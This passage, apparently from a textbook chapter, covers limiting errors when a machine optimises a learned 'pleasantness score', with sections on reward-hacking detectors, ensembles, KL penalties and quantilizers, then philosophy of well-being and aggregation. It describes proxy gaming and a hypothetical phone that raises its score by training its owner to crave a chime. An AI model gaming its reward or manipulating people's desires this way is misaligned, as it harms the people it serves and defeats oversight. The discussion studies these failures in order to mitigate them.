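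Stress tests use the same kind of search to decide whether a score is fit for use. A test built by the same people as the score may share its blind spots. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes representing the intended behaviour with a family of proxies, each with its own data, error measure and pass mark. The learner trains on some of the proxies, and evaluators check whether it also succeeds on the rest. For a pleasantness score, the training proxies might use written comparisons, while the held-back proxies use reports from people who had lived through the events. Success on the held-back proxies would be much better evidence than accuracy on more written comparisons, but only if they cover what the training proxies leave out.

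Monitoring a system while it learns can also catch errors. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested automatic detectors of proxy gaming in 15 simulated environments. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the cases of gaming, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. In controlled conditions, countermeasures reduced gaming by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. The researchers expect the trade-off to be harder in practice. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which the designers of a pleasantness score can't measure directly.

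### Using several scores at once

An ensemble combines several models so that their errors partly cancel. In the noise example, averaging four scores with independent errors divides the variance of the error by four. The share of the top score that reflects true value then rises from one half to four fifths.

The models' errors are unlikely to be independent if they learn from the same raters, who may all underestimate how quickly people adapt. If half the error variance is common to all four models, the share rises only to 62%, and no number of extra models can raise it above two thirds. Ensembles work better against rare blunders that only one model makes, since a machine can use the lowest of the four scores. Running four models takes four times as much computation, though, and using the lowest score may reject good plans that only one model underrates. Neth adds that a whole set of proxies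 can still leave something out.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Developers often penalise a machine for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, where they have some idea of what the score means. Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this penalty. They consider a machine that weighs its expected proxy reward against the KL divergence from a distribution of harmless starting policies. They prove that optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on those policies, if some of them are better than others and the designer chooses the proxy and the amount of optimisation well. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, guarantees that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but a designer who can't measure true value has no obvious way to find it.

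Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial model but did not measurably improve the gold score there. In their set-up, the penalty may have done little more than stop training sooner. Stopping sooner is useful if developers know where the gold score peaks, but it also gives up any real improvements further away.

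A KL penalty on answers treats all departures alike, even though only some of them expose errors in the score. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a method called ORPO that instead penalises changes in how often the machine encounters each situation and takes each action. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go a step further. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under some familiar policy, such as the phone's usual alarm times. Their method considers every reward function that fits this assumption and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. For a policy that stays within situations and actions the familiar policy sometimes produces, they prove that

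true gain ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the proxy gain over the familiar policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from it. Rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the familiar policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 2, the true gain is at least 0.2. If χ² is 5 and the proxy gain is still 1, the formula allows a true loss of up to 0.4.

In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case results than ORPO, and over a wide range of correlations their average rewards were also higher and varied less. The averages are stronger evidence, because a method that optimises for the worst case would be expected to do better there. The guarantee depends on knowing r, and it doesn't cover situations that the familiar policy never encounters. For example, if the phone has never sounded a siren at three in the morning, the correlation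 places no limit on how bad that would be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version in which the robot must leave every attribute missing from its proxy unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. They also suggest updating the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates, each step is an improvement. Combining the two ideas leads to the best possible state, provided each new proxy includes both the attribute where a small change matters most and the one where it matters least.

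Neth replies that these remedies require the designer to measure the attributes that were too hard to measure before. A more modest plan is to stop the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse and look for a better proxy. People need only judge whether life is improving, but harm may appear late or have another cause. The machine must also allow people to switch it off.

### Quantilizers

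A quantilizer ranks a set of ordinary plans by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2016, and Cross and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to maximisation.

The table applies this to the earlier model, in which one plan in a thousand has a huge error. The overrated plans are again of average quality, and the list of plans is very long.

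| The machine picks at random from | Chance of an overrated plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.1% | 0 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| The top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Choosing from the top 1% gives a good result however long the list is, while a maximiser's result falls towards 0 as the list grows. This result is still worse than the best plan, which has a true value of 3.85 in a list of ten thousand. The designer must also pick the percentage without knowing how common huge errors are, and in this example a tenfold mistake in one direction removes the whole benefit.

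A machine that picks at random from the top 10% of plans can make any plan at most ten times as likely as it would be if the machine picked at random from all of them. This limit is reassuring if almost all the plans are ordinary and harmless, but not if many are dangerous or if a machine generated them to score well. The risk also accumulates with repeated choices. A phone that picks an alarm time this way each morning has a 1% chance of choosing an overrated one on any given day and a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year. This hardly matters for alarm times, because the owner can change the setting the next day.

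## Objections to treating pleasantness as the good

Designers use ensembles, quantilizers and similar remedies to limit the damage from errors in a score. But suppose the phone could predict exactly how pleasant each possible morning would be for its owner. Choosing the most pleasant one would always be best for her only if hedonists about well-being are right that nothing but pleasure and pain counts towards how well her life goes. Well-being here means what is good for a person in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025).

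### The case for hedonism

Pleasure seems good to whoever feels it. Someone getting into a hot bath on a cold evening doesn't need an argument that the feeling is worth having. *Pleasure* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) describes pleasure as something that "presents as good and attractive". Other supposed goods look doubtful without it. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2003) gives the example of a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has all the virtues, but enjoys none of it. Other people may benefit a great deal from her life, but it is hard to see how she does.

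Hedonism also offers a common measure. A person choosing between an evening with friends and an evening of study can ask which would bring her more total enjoyment, now and later. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that on reflection people value things like knowledge and virtue roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce, and that no other standard would let us weigh such things against each other. A designer who needs one number for every scenario has a reason to like this argument. But a common measure would be convenient whether or not pleasure is the only good, so its convenience isn't evidence that hedonism is true.

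Crisp also tries to explain why so many people value things other than pleasure. Hunter-gatherers probably gave food and status to those who achieved the most, so people might have come to prize achievement even if it had no value beyond the enjoyment it brings. He accepts that evolution explains the pursuit of pleasure too, so his argument also depends on the claim that the value of pleasure survives this kind of reflection better, because people everywhere have sought pleasure while some cultures have cared little about individual achievement.

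Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defended Sidgwick's ethics in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), also distrust the intuitions that count against hedonism. They think moral judgements can distort people's answers about what is good for a person. Most of this dispute concerns one thought experiment.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would not know that she was in it. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a mistake. In his view, we want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain kind of person, and we want contact with a reality that people did not make. As an argument against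 hedonism, the thought experiment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine that contains more pleasure than a real life is better for the person who lives it.
2. The life in the machine is not better for her.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about the second premise. Its main support is that most people say they would refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that even a common preference doesn't prove that its object is good. Most people want to be rich, for example, but not caring about money isn't a mistake. The argument is more convincing as an inference to the best explanation, according to which so many people care about reality because contact with it is good for them. This version fails if something else explains their refusal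 better.

### Testing the refusal

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of 79 students given Nozick's scenario chose reality over the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that it would malfunction. Others mentioned their responsibilities, although Nozick had specified that everyone else could plug in too. In a 2018 study by Löhr, misreadings of this kind affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

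People may also refuse because of what psychologists call status quo bias, a reluctance to give up the life they have, whatever it is like. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the starting point. He asked students to imagine learning that a machine had produced their whole life so far, and then to choose between staying and leaving. One version gave no information about the real life outside. In another, the student was really an inmate in a maximum security prison, and in a third, a millionaire in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results.

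Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Participants had to say whether the machine or reality would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, used a similar scenario but made the two lives equally enjoyable.

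| Scenario | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Leave it for a millionaire's life in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Leave it for prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Boris, with a much more enjoyable life in the machine (Weijers) | about 45% |
| Boris, with two equally enjoyable lives (Cosker-Rowland) | 90% |

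The drop from 84% to about half suggests that attachment to a familiar life explains much of the resistance to Nozick's machine. It can't easily explain all of it. If people cared only about keeping the life they had, nearly everyone in De Brigard's first version would have stayed, but about half left for a life they knew nothing about. (Some may simply have been curious.)

De Brigard's groups were also small, with only 24 people in the prison version. Smith objected that De Brigard's scenarios treat relationships differently from Nozick's, and Weijers accepts that this may have made status quo bias look stronger than it is. An earlier version of the Boris study gives a cleaner comparison. In that version, 75 of 124 people (60%) chose the machine when Boris had already spent half his life in one, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when he had not. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*,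 raises risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing, which would explain a refusal without giving reality any value.

These results considerably weaken the claim that people would give up any amount of pleasure to stay in touch with reality. But hedonism is false if anything besides pleasure counts at all, and someone can think that reality counts but pleasure counts more. Suppose being real adds 10 points to a life's value. The machine is then the better choice if it offers 30 extra points of pleasure, and reality is better if the pleasure is equal. Cosker-Rowland argues that many people think roughly this way. This would explain why De Brigard's students were so much less willing to leave for prison than for Monaco, and why nearly everyone chose reality for Boris when he would lose no pleasure by it.

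The survey behind the 90% figure didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. Cosker-Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality thought that it made no difference. A harder objection to answer is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice in this version. A participant who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, because it can't be worse for Boris and might be better. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much people value reality or how sure they are that it has any value. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that people may prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it can contribute to the world and a simulated one can't.

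A further experiment by Hindriks and Douven (2018) fits Nozick's view better. They replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves their perception of the world intact, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Losing contact with reality may be a large part of what people dislike about the machine, though a pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes. The thought experiment still provides some evidence that reality matters to how well a life goes, but it is weaker than the quick refutation of hedonism that many textbooks present.

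A pleasantness score leaves out anything beyond how a life feels, such as whether a person is really loved, even if the raters believe it matters. The philosopher Shelly Kagan compares a businessman whose family loves him and whose colleagues respect him with another who has the same experiences but whom everyone is deceiving. An ETHICS rater who followed the instructions would have to rate the two lives equally. A machine that maximised the score would likewise rank a real friend no higher than a convincing imitation. The dataset is also unlikely to include Kagan's comparison, because workers typically wrote the scenarios in the first person, and a narrator who described the deception would already know about it.

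A system that maximizes pleasantness might produce pleasure directly, without simulating a world. In 2021, Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to judge a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that provides constant pleasure, like the high from heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future that we should want to achieve. Some may have found it disgusting or boring, or judged it morally, so the result isn't a clean test of hedonism about well-being.

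### Haydn and the oyster

In another of Crisp's examples, a soul in heaven can be born as the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be cheerful, successful and popular and will die at 77, or as an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn contains a thousand times as much pleasure as a year as an oyster, an oyster life longer than 77,000 years contains more pleasure in total, but many people would still choose Haydn's life.

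John Stuart Mill proposed an answer to this kind of objection in the nineteenth century. He thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration, and that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both prefers. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is so much higher in quality that quantity hardly matters. Mill's test is a pairwise comparison in which only people who have experienced both pleasures can be raters. The workers who ranked the ETHICS scenarios did not have to meet this condition, and nobody could meet it when comparing Haydn's life with an oyster's, because nobody has lived both.

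Critics reply that Mill faces a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, his appeal to quality seems to add nothing to intensity and duration. If they are better because they are nobler, something other than pleasure has value, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

Crisp tries to avoid both positions with the example of a woman who compares a glass of ice-cold lemonade with *Pride and Prejudice*. She enjoyed the novel for its wit, syntax and characters, and would not enjoy any amount of lemonade as much. These qualities explain why she enjoyed the novel so much, but on Crisp's view it was good for her only because she enjoyed it.

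A utility function can represent this preference if extra oyster time is worth less and less. If each century of oyster life were worth half as much as the one before, even an endless life would be worth no more than twice its first century. But the hedonist would have to explain why an oyster that never gets bored gains less from its tenth century than from its first. If a machine instead followed a strict rule that any higher pleasure outweighs any amount of lower pleasure, then under uncertainty it would give up a lifetime of ordinary comforts for a tiny increase in the chance of enjoying one good novel.

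Some hedonists accept that a long enough oyster life is better. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because nobody can really imagine 77,000 years of anything. People may also be rejecting the oyster's life because they imagine the tedium they would feel, which the oyster would not.

### Pleasure in another's suffering

Most people think a bully who enjoys humiliating a classmate should not enjoy it. Bentham accepted that even the pleasure of ill-will is good in itself, and thought it bad only because of the harm that comes with it. A hedonist about well-being can also separate what is good for the bully from what is morally good, and say that the pleasure makes his life go slightly better without justifying what he did.

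Critics may object that the value of a pleasure depends partly on its object, even when the pleasure harms no one. Suppose one man spends an hour enjoying the false belief that his rival is in agony, and another spends an hour enjoying a comedy just as much. Hedonists must say that both hours are equally good for the two men. They can explain our discomfort as a judgement about the first man's character, or as a sensible habit of associating cruelty with later harm. Someone who still thinks the first hour is worse for the man himself has reason to accept the objection.

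A high score for the bully's scenario would be a correct prediction of pleasantness. Trouble starts when a machine adds that score to the victim's and lets the bully's enjoyment offset part of the pain. With enough delighted onlookers, the total could favour the humiliation. (The utility monster, which the next section discusses, is a more extreme case of a total that favours whoever gets the most pleasure.)

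### Contentment with very little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object that people can adapt to deprivation. A woman who has long lived in poverty, or with a husband who makes all her decisions, may learn to hope for little and take real pleasure in small comforts. Her days could then be as pleasant as those of a woman with good health, an education and the freedom to choose her work. A machine that compared the two women by pleasantness would rate their lives equally and would not count the first woman's deprivation as a reason to help her.

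Hedonists can reply that adaptation is rarely complete. Hunger, fear and untreated illness continue to hurt, and they shorten lives. If the poorer woman's days average 6 out of 10 for 50 years and would have averaged 7 for 80 years in better conditions, deprivation lowers her lifetime total from 560 to 300. Hedonists therefore have a strong reason to help most deprived people. But they have no such reason to help someone who has adapted completely and will live just as long either way. Sen and Nussbaum think that she too is missing something, and they would assess her life by what she is able to do and be.

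Raters' mistakes could hide this problem. People underestimate how much they would adapt, so a rater who reads about the poorer woman's life will probably think it less pleasant than she finds it. A score learned from such ratings would lead the machine to help her. If the designer corrected the score using the woman's own reports, it would measure pleasantness more accurately but become a worse guide to her needs, at least by Sen and Nussbaum's standard.

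### Is pleasure one quantity?

Eating good food, walking briskly in the country and listening to music don't seem to share any single sensation. This objection, known as the heterogeneity problem, applies to hedonists who talk about more and less pleasure, because they assume that all pleasures vary along one scale.

Felt-quality theories hold that pleasures have something in common in how they feel. Kagan suggested that pleasantness might be like volume. A bell and a car horn sound quite different, yet we can rank them by loudness. In 2003, Crisp was unconvinced, because we can pick out volume when we attend to sounds but can't find a similar common property when we attend to pleasures. He later changed his mind, and *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006) defends the view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions a similar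 comparison with colours, which differ greatly from one another but are all colours.

According to attitude theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how the person responds to it. In a simple version, the response is wanting the experience to continue. The philosopher Justin Gosling's counterexample is someone who enjoys a faint whiff of scent but would feel sick if it lingered. In Crisp's 2003 version, which avoids this problem, the person wants the experience while having it, and wants it because of how it feels. The last condition keeps an artist's painful stress from counting as pleasure when she welcomes it because she thinks it is valuable.

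The two theories can imply different judgments about the phone owner's run in the rain. The run is unpleasant if pleasantness is a feeling tone that the cold and breathlessness lack, but it is a pleasure if pleasantness depends on her attitude and she likes those sensations as she has them. The ETHICS raters ranked scenarios by pleasantness without choosing a theory, so two raters could picture the same run and rank it differently. Video to Valence found that joy alone hardly predicts pleasantness, which either theory can explain.

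Attitude theories bring hedonism close to the rival view that getting what we want is good for us. If wanting an experience makes it good for someone, it is unclear why wanting a friendship doesn't make the friendship good for her. Crisp answered that only experiences can count toward well-being. He also considered an angel who offers to make the soul intensely want the oyster's sensations while having them. On an attitude theory, stronger desire means more enjoyment, and Crisp accepted that the oyster life could then be better for the altered soul.

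### Desire theories and objective lists

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* sets out Derek Parfit's standard classification of theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories, and objective-list theories. On an objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

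Desire theories easily account for most people's objection to the experience machine. A woman who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants from a machine that makes her think she has written one. Economists adopted desire theories for the more practical reason that choices are easier to observe than feelings.

The simplest desire theory counts only what a person wants now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an angry boy who holds a gun to his own head because his mother won't let him go to a nightclub. He most wants to pull the trigger, but doing so would obviously not be good for him. Adding up fulfilled desires over a whole life avoids this problem but faces another objection from Parfit, who describes a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking the drug would add thousands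 of strong, fulfilled desires to a life, but nobody has a reason to start.

Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves the problem of addiction, since most people would rather not be addicts. But a monk who entered the monastery as a young orphan may prefer to stay only because he has no idea what working outside as a cook or gardener would be like. The next refinement is to consider what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who has this knowledge and still wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is best for her, while others conclude that even informed desires can't be what makes a life good.

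Each theory would require a different question on the rating form.

| Theory | Question for the rater | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Which would feel better to her while it lasts? | A pleasant illusion |
| Present desires | Which does she want more now? | The angry boy |
| Sum of desires | In which life would more of her desires be fulfilled, counting strong ones more? | The drug |
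| Desires about her whole life | Which life would she choose as a whole? | The monk |
| Informed desires | Which would she want if she knew the facts? | The grass-counter |
| Objective list | Which contains more knowledge, friendship and so on? | Achievement without enjoyment |

The second, third and fourth questions are about one person's desires, so she is normally the best person to answer them. Seven strangers who say which option they would choose provide evidence about their own desires. The informed-desire question is hypothetical, and even she can't be sure of the answer. It may also be incomplete because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, giving someone a thing she would want if informed doesn't fulfil any desire unless she actually wants it.

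To use the objective-list question, someone has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts. Critics call such lists elitist because they can include things a person neither enjoys nor wants. Hybrid theories respond that knowledge or friendship benefits someone only if she also enjoys or wants it, so the form would need another question about whether she does. A designer can also put autonomy on the list. Believing that opera is good for the phone's owner doesn't commit anyone to making her listen to it, because a theory of well-being doesn't by itself determine when it is right to interfere.

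### Replacing pleasantness with preference

A designer worried by the experience machine might train the score on what people want instead of what they find pleasant. This removes some problems, because the score could give weight to people's desire for real experiences. It would also reflect the choice of someone who takes a job knowing that another would make her happier, as some people in Benjamin and colleagues' survey said they would.

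Other problems remain under a desire theory. The bully wants to humiliate his classmate as well as enjoying it. The woman who has adapted to poverty may want very little, so her preferences understate her needs just as her contentment does. A standard desire theory also implies that people who want to enter the experience machine would be better off inside it, even though most people think such a life isn't good.

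Preferences also depend on information. Suppose the phone's owner always chooses the bus because she doesn't know about a quiet cycle path beside the river. A score fitted to her choices would rank the bus higher, and the phone would have no reason to mention the path. Asking what she would want if she knew about the path helps here, but only because the missing fact is obvious. For a choice like the monk's, a description of life outside may not tell him how he would feel about it.

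Manipulated preferences are a more serious problem, because a machine that acts on the score can also raise it by changing what people want. A phone could train its owner to crave a particular chime and then play it every hour, much like Parfit's drug. Suppose each chime fulfils a desire of strength 1, and finishing a marathon fulfils one of strength 1,000. At sixteen chimes a day, the phone can add as much to the score in about nine weeks as the marathon would, without helping its owner run.

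The designer could tell the phone to count only the desires its owner had before it started to influence her. That would stop the phone from gaining by making her want the chime, but it would also exclude a love of running that she acquired because the phone once suggested a short jog. To treat the two cases differently, the designer has to say which ways of changing a person's desires are acceptable. The designer can't decide that from her present preferences alone, because she now wants both the run and the chime.

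## Objections to maximising a total

Even if the designer solves these problems and the machine measures everyone's well-being perfectly and on one scale, whatever well-being consists of, it still has to decide between people. A machine that maximises the total will not set an early alarm if the phone's owner would gain 3 units from it and her partner would lose 4. Many philosophers think that adding up well-being in this way can justify serious wrongs, although it looks fair because a unit counts the same whoever gets it.

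### One person's loss and another's gain

Going to the dentist makes sense for a person if an unpleasant hour lowers her well-being by 2 units but saves her 5 later. A machine that maximises total well-being treats a loss of 2 to her and a gain of 5 to a stranger in the same way, although she ends up 2 units worse off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians apply one person's way of making choices to a whole society, and that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In a line quoted in *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* (2020), he adds that the right principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing. A society consists of many people, so the principle that suits one person may not suit a society.

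*The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) considers three ways to understand this complaint. One is about compensation. The owner's later comfort makes up for her hour at the dentist, but nothing makes up for a loss she suffers for a stranger. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts some losses of this kind. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that equal concern for people simply means giving equal weight to their interests. These replies succeed against a ban on all uncompensated losses, but they don't show that every net gain justifies such a loss.

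The complaint may instead be that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has only enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent between them as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each person separately, and so feel torn between them and regret the loss of whoever dies. This is a good defence of utilitarians' attitudes, but it makes little difference to a machine, which would choose the same action with or without regret.

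The third version is an objection to adding small benefits together. In T. M. Scanlon's example, an accident in a television transmitter room leaves a man called Jones in severe pain, and helping him within the next hour would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. If Jones would lose 100 units of utility by waiting and each viewer would lose 0.01 from the interruption, leaving him there gives the higher total when more than 10,000 people are watching.

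Parfit defended adding up benefits across people with an argument about repeated choices. For each member of a community of just over a million people, someone chooses whether to give that person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. Always choosing the year gives each person one more year, while always choosing the minutes gives each person about a million minutes, or roughly two years. Chappell and Meissner add that the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, so the minutes must be worth more even if the choice comes up only once. A critic can answer that everyone in Parfit's community gains in the end, whereas Jones gets nothing in return for his hour of pain.

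Rawls's complaint also applies to Harsanyi's premise that a group should evaluate gambles as one person would. If two people are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, tossing a coin has the same expected total well-being as giving the dose to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance. A utilitarian could count unfairness as a bad feature of the outcome, but the machine would then maximise something other than total well-being.

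### The utility monster

Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose ten people share 100 loaves of bread. Nine of them get 1 unit of well-being from each loaf, and the tenth, the monster, gets 100. Equal shares give a total of 1,090, but giving the monster everything gives 10,000, so a machine that maximises the total would give the monster all the bread and let the other nine starve.

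The monster still gets almost everything even if each extra loaf is worth less than the one before. If an ordinary person's well-being is the square root of her number of loaves and the monster's is a hundred times the square root of its own, the distribution with the highest total gives the monster 99.9 loaves. A milder version could happen at home if the owner's partner felt everything ten times as strongly as she did. The phone would then settle most of their disagreements in his favour.

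Parfit doubted that anyone can really imagine the utility monster. To outweigh billions of people, its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best human life, and intuitions about something unimaginable are weak evidence. This reply is less reassuring if such beings could be built. In 2021, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed the possibility of digital minds that turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people do.

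In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell considers a monster that begins in massive suffering. Sacrificing a great deal to help it may seem right, which casts doubt on the original objection. But unlike Nozick's happy monster, the suffering monster is worse off than the people who help it. People's reactions to the two cases might show that they care about who is worst off, which the total does not reflect.

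### Giving priority to the worse off

A designer can build this concern into the formula. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. A prioritarian machine transforms each person's well-being with a concave function, which flattens as well-being rises, and adds up the results. A machine that follows maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. The table compares three plans for home-care visits to three people, using the square root as the concave function.

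| Plan | Ana | Bo | Cara | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 16 | 4 | **120** | 16 | 4 |
| Y | 64 | 36 | 9 | 109 | **17** | 9 |
| Z | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 12 | **16** |

The plain sum is highest for plan X, which leaves Cara with 4 units, compared with 9 under Y and 16 under Z. The prioritarian sum is highest for Y, where total well-being is 11 units lower than under X but Bo and Cara are better off. Maximin selects Z, which leaves Ana with 48 fewer units than Y and Bo with 20 fewer, in exchange for 7 more for Cara.

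The prioritarian sum also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to everyone's well-being doesn't change which plan ranks first under the plain sum or maximin, but it changes the sums of square roots to 35.1 for X and 34.9 for Y, so the machine switches to X. Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero, though a perfect measure of well-being might have one.

A prioritarian machine can make a worse choice for a person even when no one else is affected. Suppose one treatment has an even chance of leaving Cara at 100 or at 0, which gives her an expected well-being of 50. The machine would instead choose a treatment that leaves her at 36 for certain, because it maximises the expected square root of well-being, which is 5 for the gamble and 6 for the certain result.

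Here is how the rules would share the loaves when the monster gets 100 units from each:

| Rule | Loaves for each ordinary person | Loaves for the monster |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 0.9 | 91.7 |
| Sum of logarithms | 10 | 10 |
| Maximin | 11.1 | 0.1 |

How well a prioritarian rule protects people from the monster depends on how quickly the function flattens. Maximin protects them completely from a happy monster but not from a miserable one that gains almost nothing from each loaf. A machine following maximin would keep feeding the miserable monster until everyone else was nearly as badly off. Chappell and Meissner point out that, taken literally, maximin would also favour giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth over preventing a nuclear war that would happen after that person's death.

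Parfit thought that giving priority to the worse off explains the case of Jones better than refusing to add up benefits does. Someone who considers only the largest individual benefit would give one adult fifty more years of life rather than give five more years to each of a million children with cancer. A prioritarian would help the children, and would also help Jones unless the audience was enormous. As long as the priority is finite, some number of viewers would outweigh his pain. Chappell and Meissner suspect that people resist this conclusion because of scope insensitivity, the same failure to respond to large numbers that appeared in RoBERTa's scores.

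### The transplant case

None of these formulas protects people's rights. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who will die without organ transplants. A healthy young man with compatible organs comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him to donate them, and he refuses. Killing him would save the five, so it gives a higher plain sum and a higher prioritarian sum if all six have similar lives ahead of them. Maximin ranks the two options equally, because somebody dies either way. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon must not operate.

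Yet everyone Thomson asked also thought the driver of a runaway trolley may turn it away from five people and towards one. Philippa Foot, who first raised the puzzle, proposed that killing is worse than letting die. The surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver kills somebody either way. Thomson replied with the case of a bystander who can throw a switch. If he does nothing, he only lets the five die, but she thought he may still turn the trolley.

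Kant's ethics suggests another explanation, which is that the surgeon uses the young man as a means. The surgeon could not save his patients without the young man, but the bystander could save the five even if nobody were on the side track. Thomson tested this idea by making the side track loop back towards the five, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley. The bystander now needs him too, but Thomson thought it would still be permissible to turn the trolley. A designer who wanted to program the relevant right would therefore struggle to define it.

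Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. A large penalty in the total does not set such a limit. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, imagines that unless you kill one innocent person, somebody else will kill two. If every killing costs a million points, a machine in your place should kill, because it would lose one million points instead of two. A side constraint would forbid it to kill even to prevent the other two killings. The veto in Jiminy Cricket was closer to a side constraint, because it applied to the agent's own next action.

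A side constraint against killing also forbids an agent to kill one person in order to kill fewer people overall. In another of Thomson's cases, the surgeon poisoned the five patients to inherit their money and now regrets it. If they die, he will have murdered five people, while operating would mean killing only one. Thomson still thought he was not permitted to operate.

### Trust, rules and everyday thinking

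Utilitarians can agree that the surgeon should not operate. If the killing became known, people would avoid hospitals. Operating saves four lives on balance, so a 1% chance of discovery would cancel the gain if discovery led to 400 deaths. The argument is stronger for a machine, because one program may run in thousands of hospitals and its makers could hardly keep its policy secret.

Critics respond by stipulating that nobody will ever find out. Utilitarians reply that intuitions are least reliable in bizarre cases like this, because people learned them in a world where secrets come out and surgeons make mistakes. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) considers a similar possibility, that attacking someone differs from harming her as a side effect only in the usual chances of harm and benefit. This could explain why people still object to the secret killing. But it would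 make the main reason against killing the young man what usually happens to other people, when he seems to have a complaint of his own.

Rule utilitarians evaluate rules instead of single acts. In a version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, an act is right if it follows the code of rules that would produce the most well-being if nearly everyone accepted it. Such a code would surely forbid surgeons to kill patients for their organs. Foot thought this gives up what makes utilitarianism attractive, the idea that it is always a mistake to prefer a worse outcome to a better one. If breaking a rule would do more good on one occasion, someone who cares only about well-being needs a reason to follow it anyway.

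Hare's two-level theory, which the firefighting robot used, keeps results as the final standard. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that people should choose their principles by thinking carefully about results, then follow them in everyday life without recalculating. They have too little time and information to calculate each case, and they easily deceive themselves in their own favour. Aiming directly at a goal can also be a bad way to reach it, as in Brown's example of trying to fall asleep.

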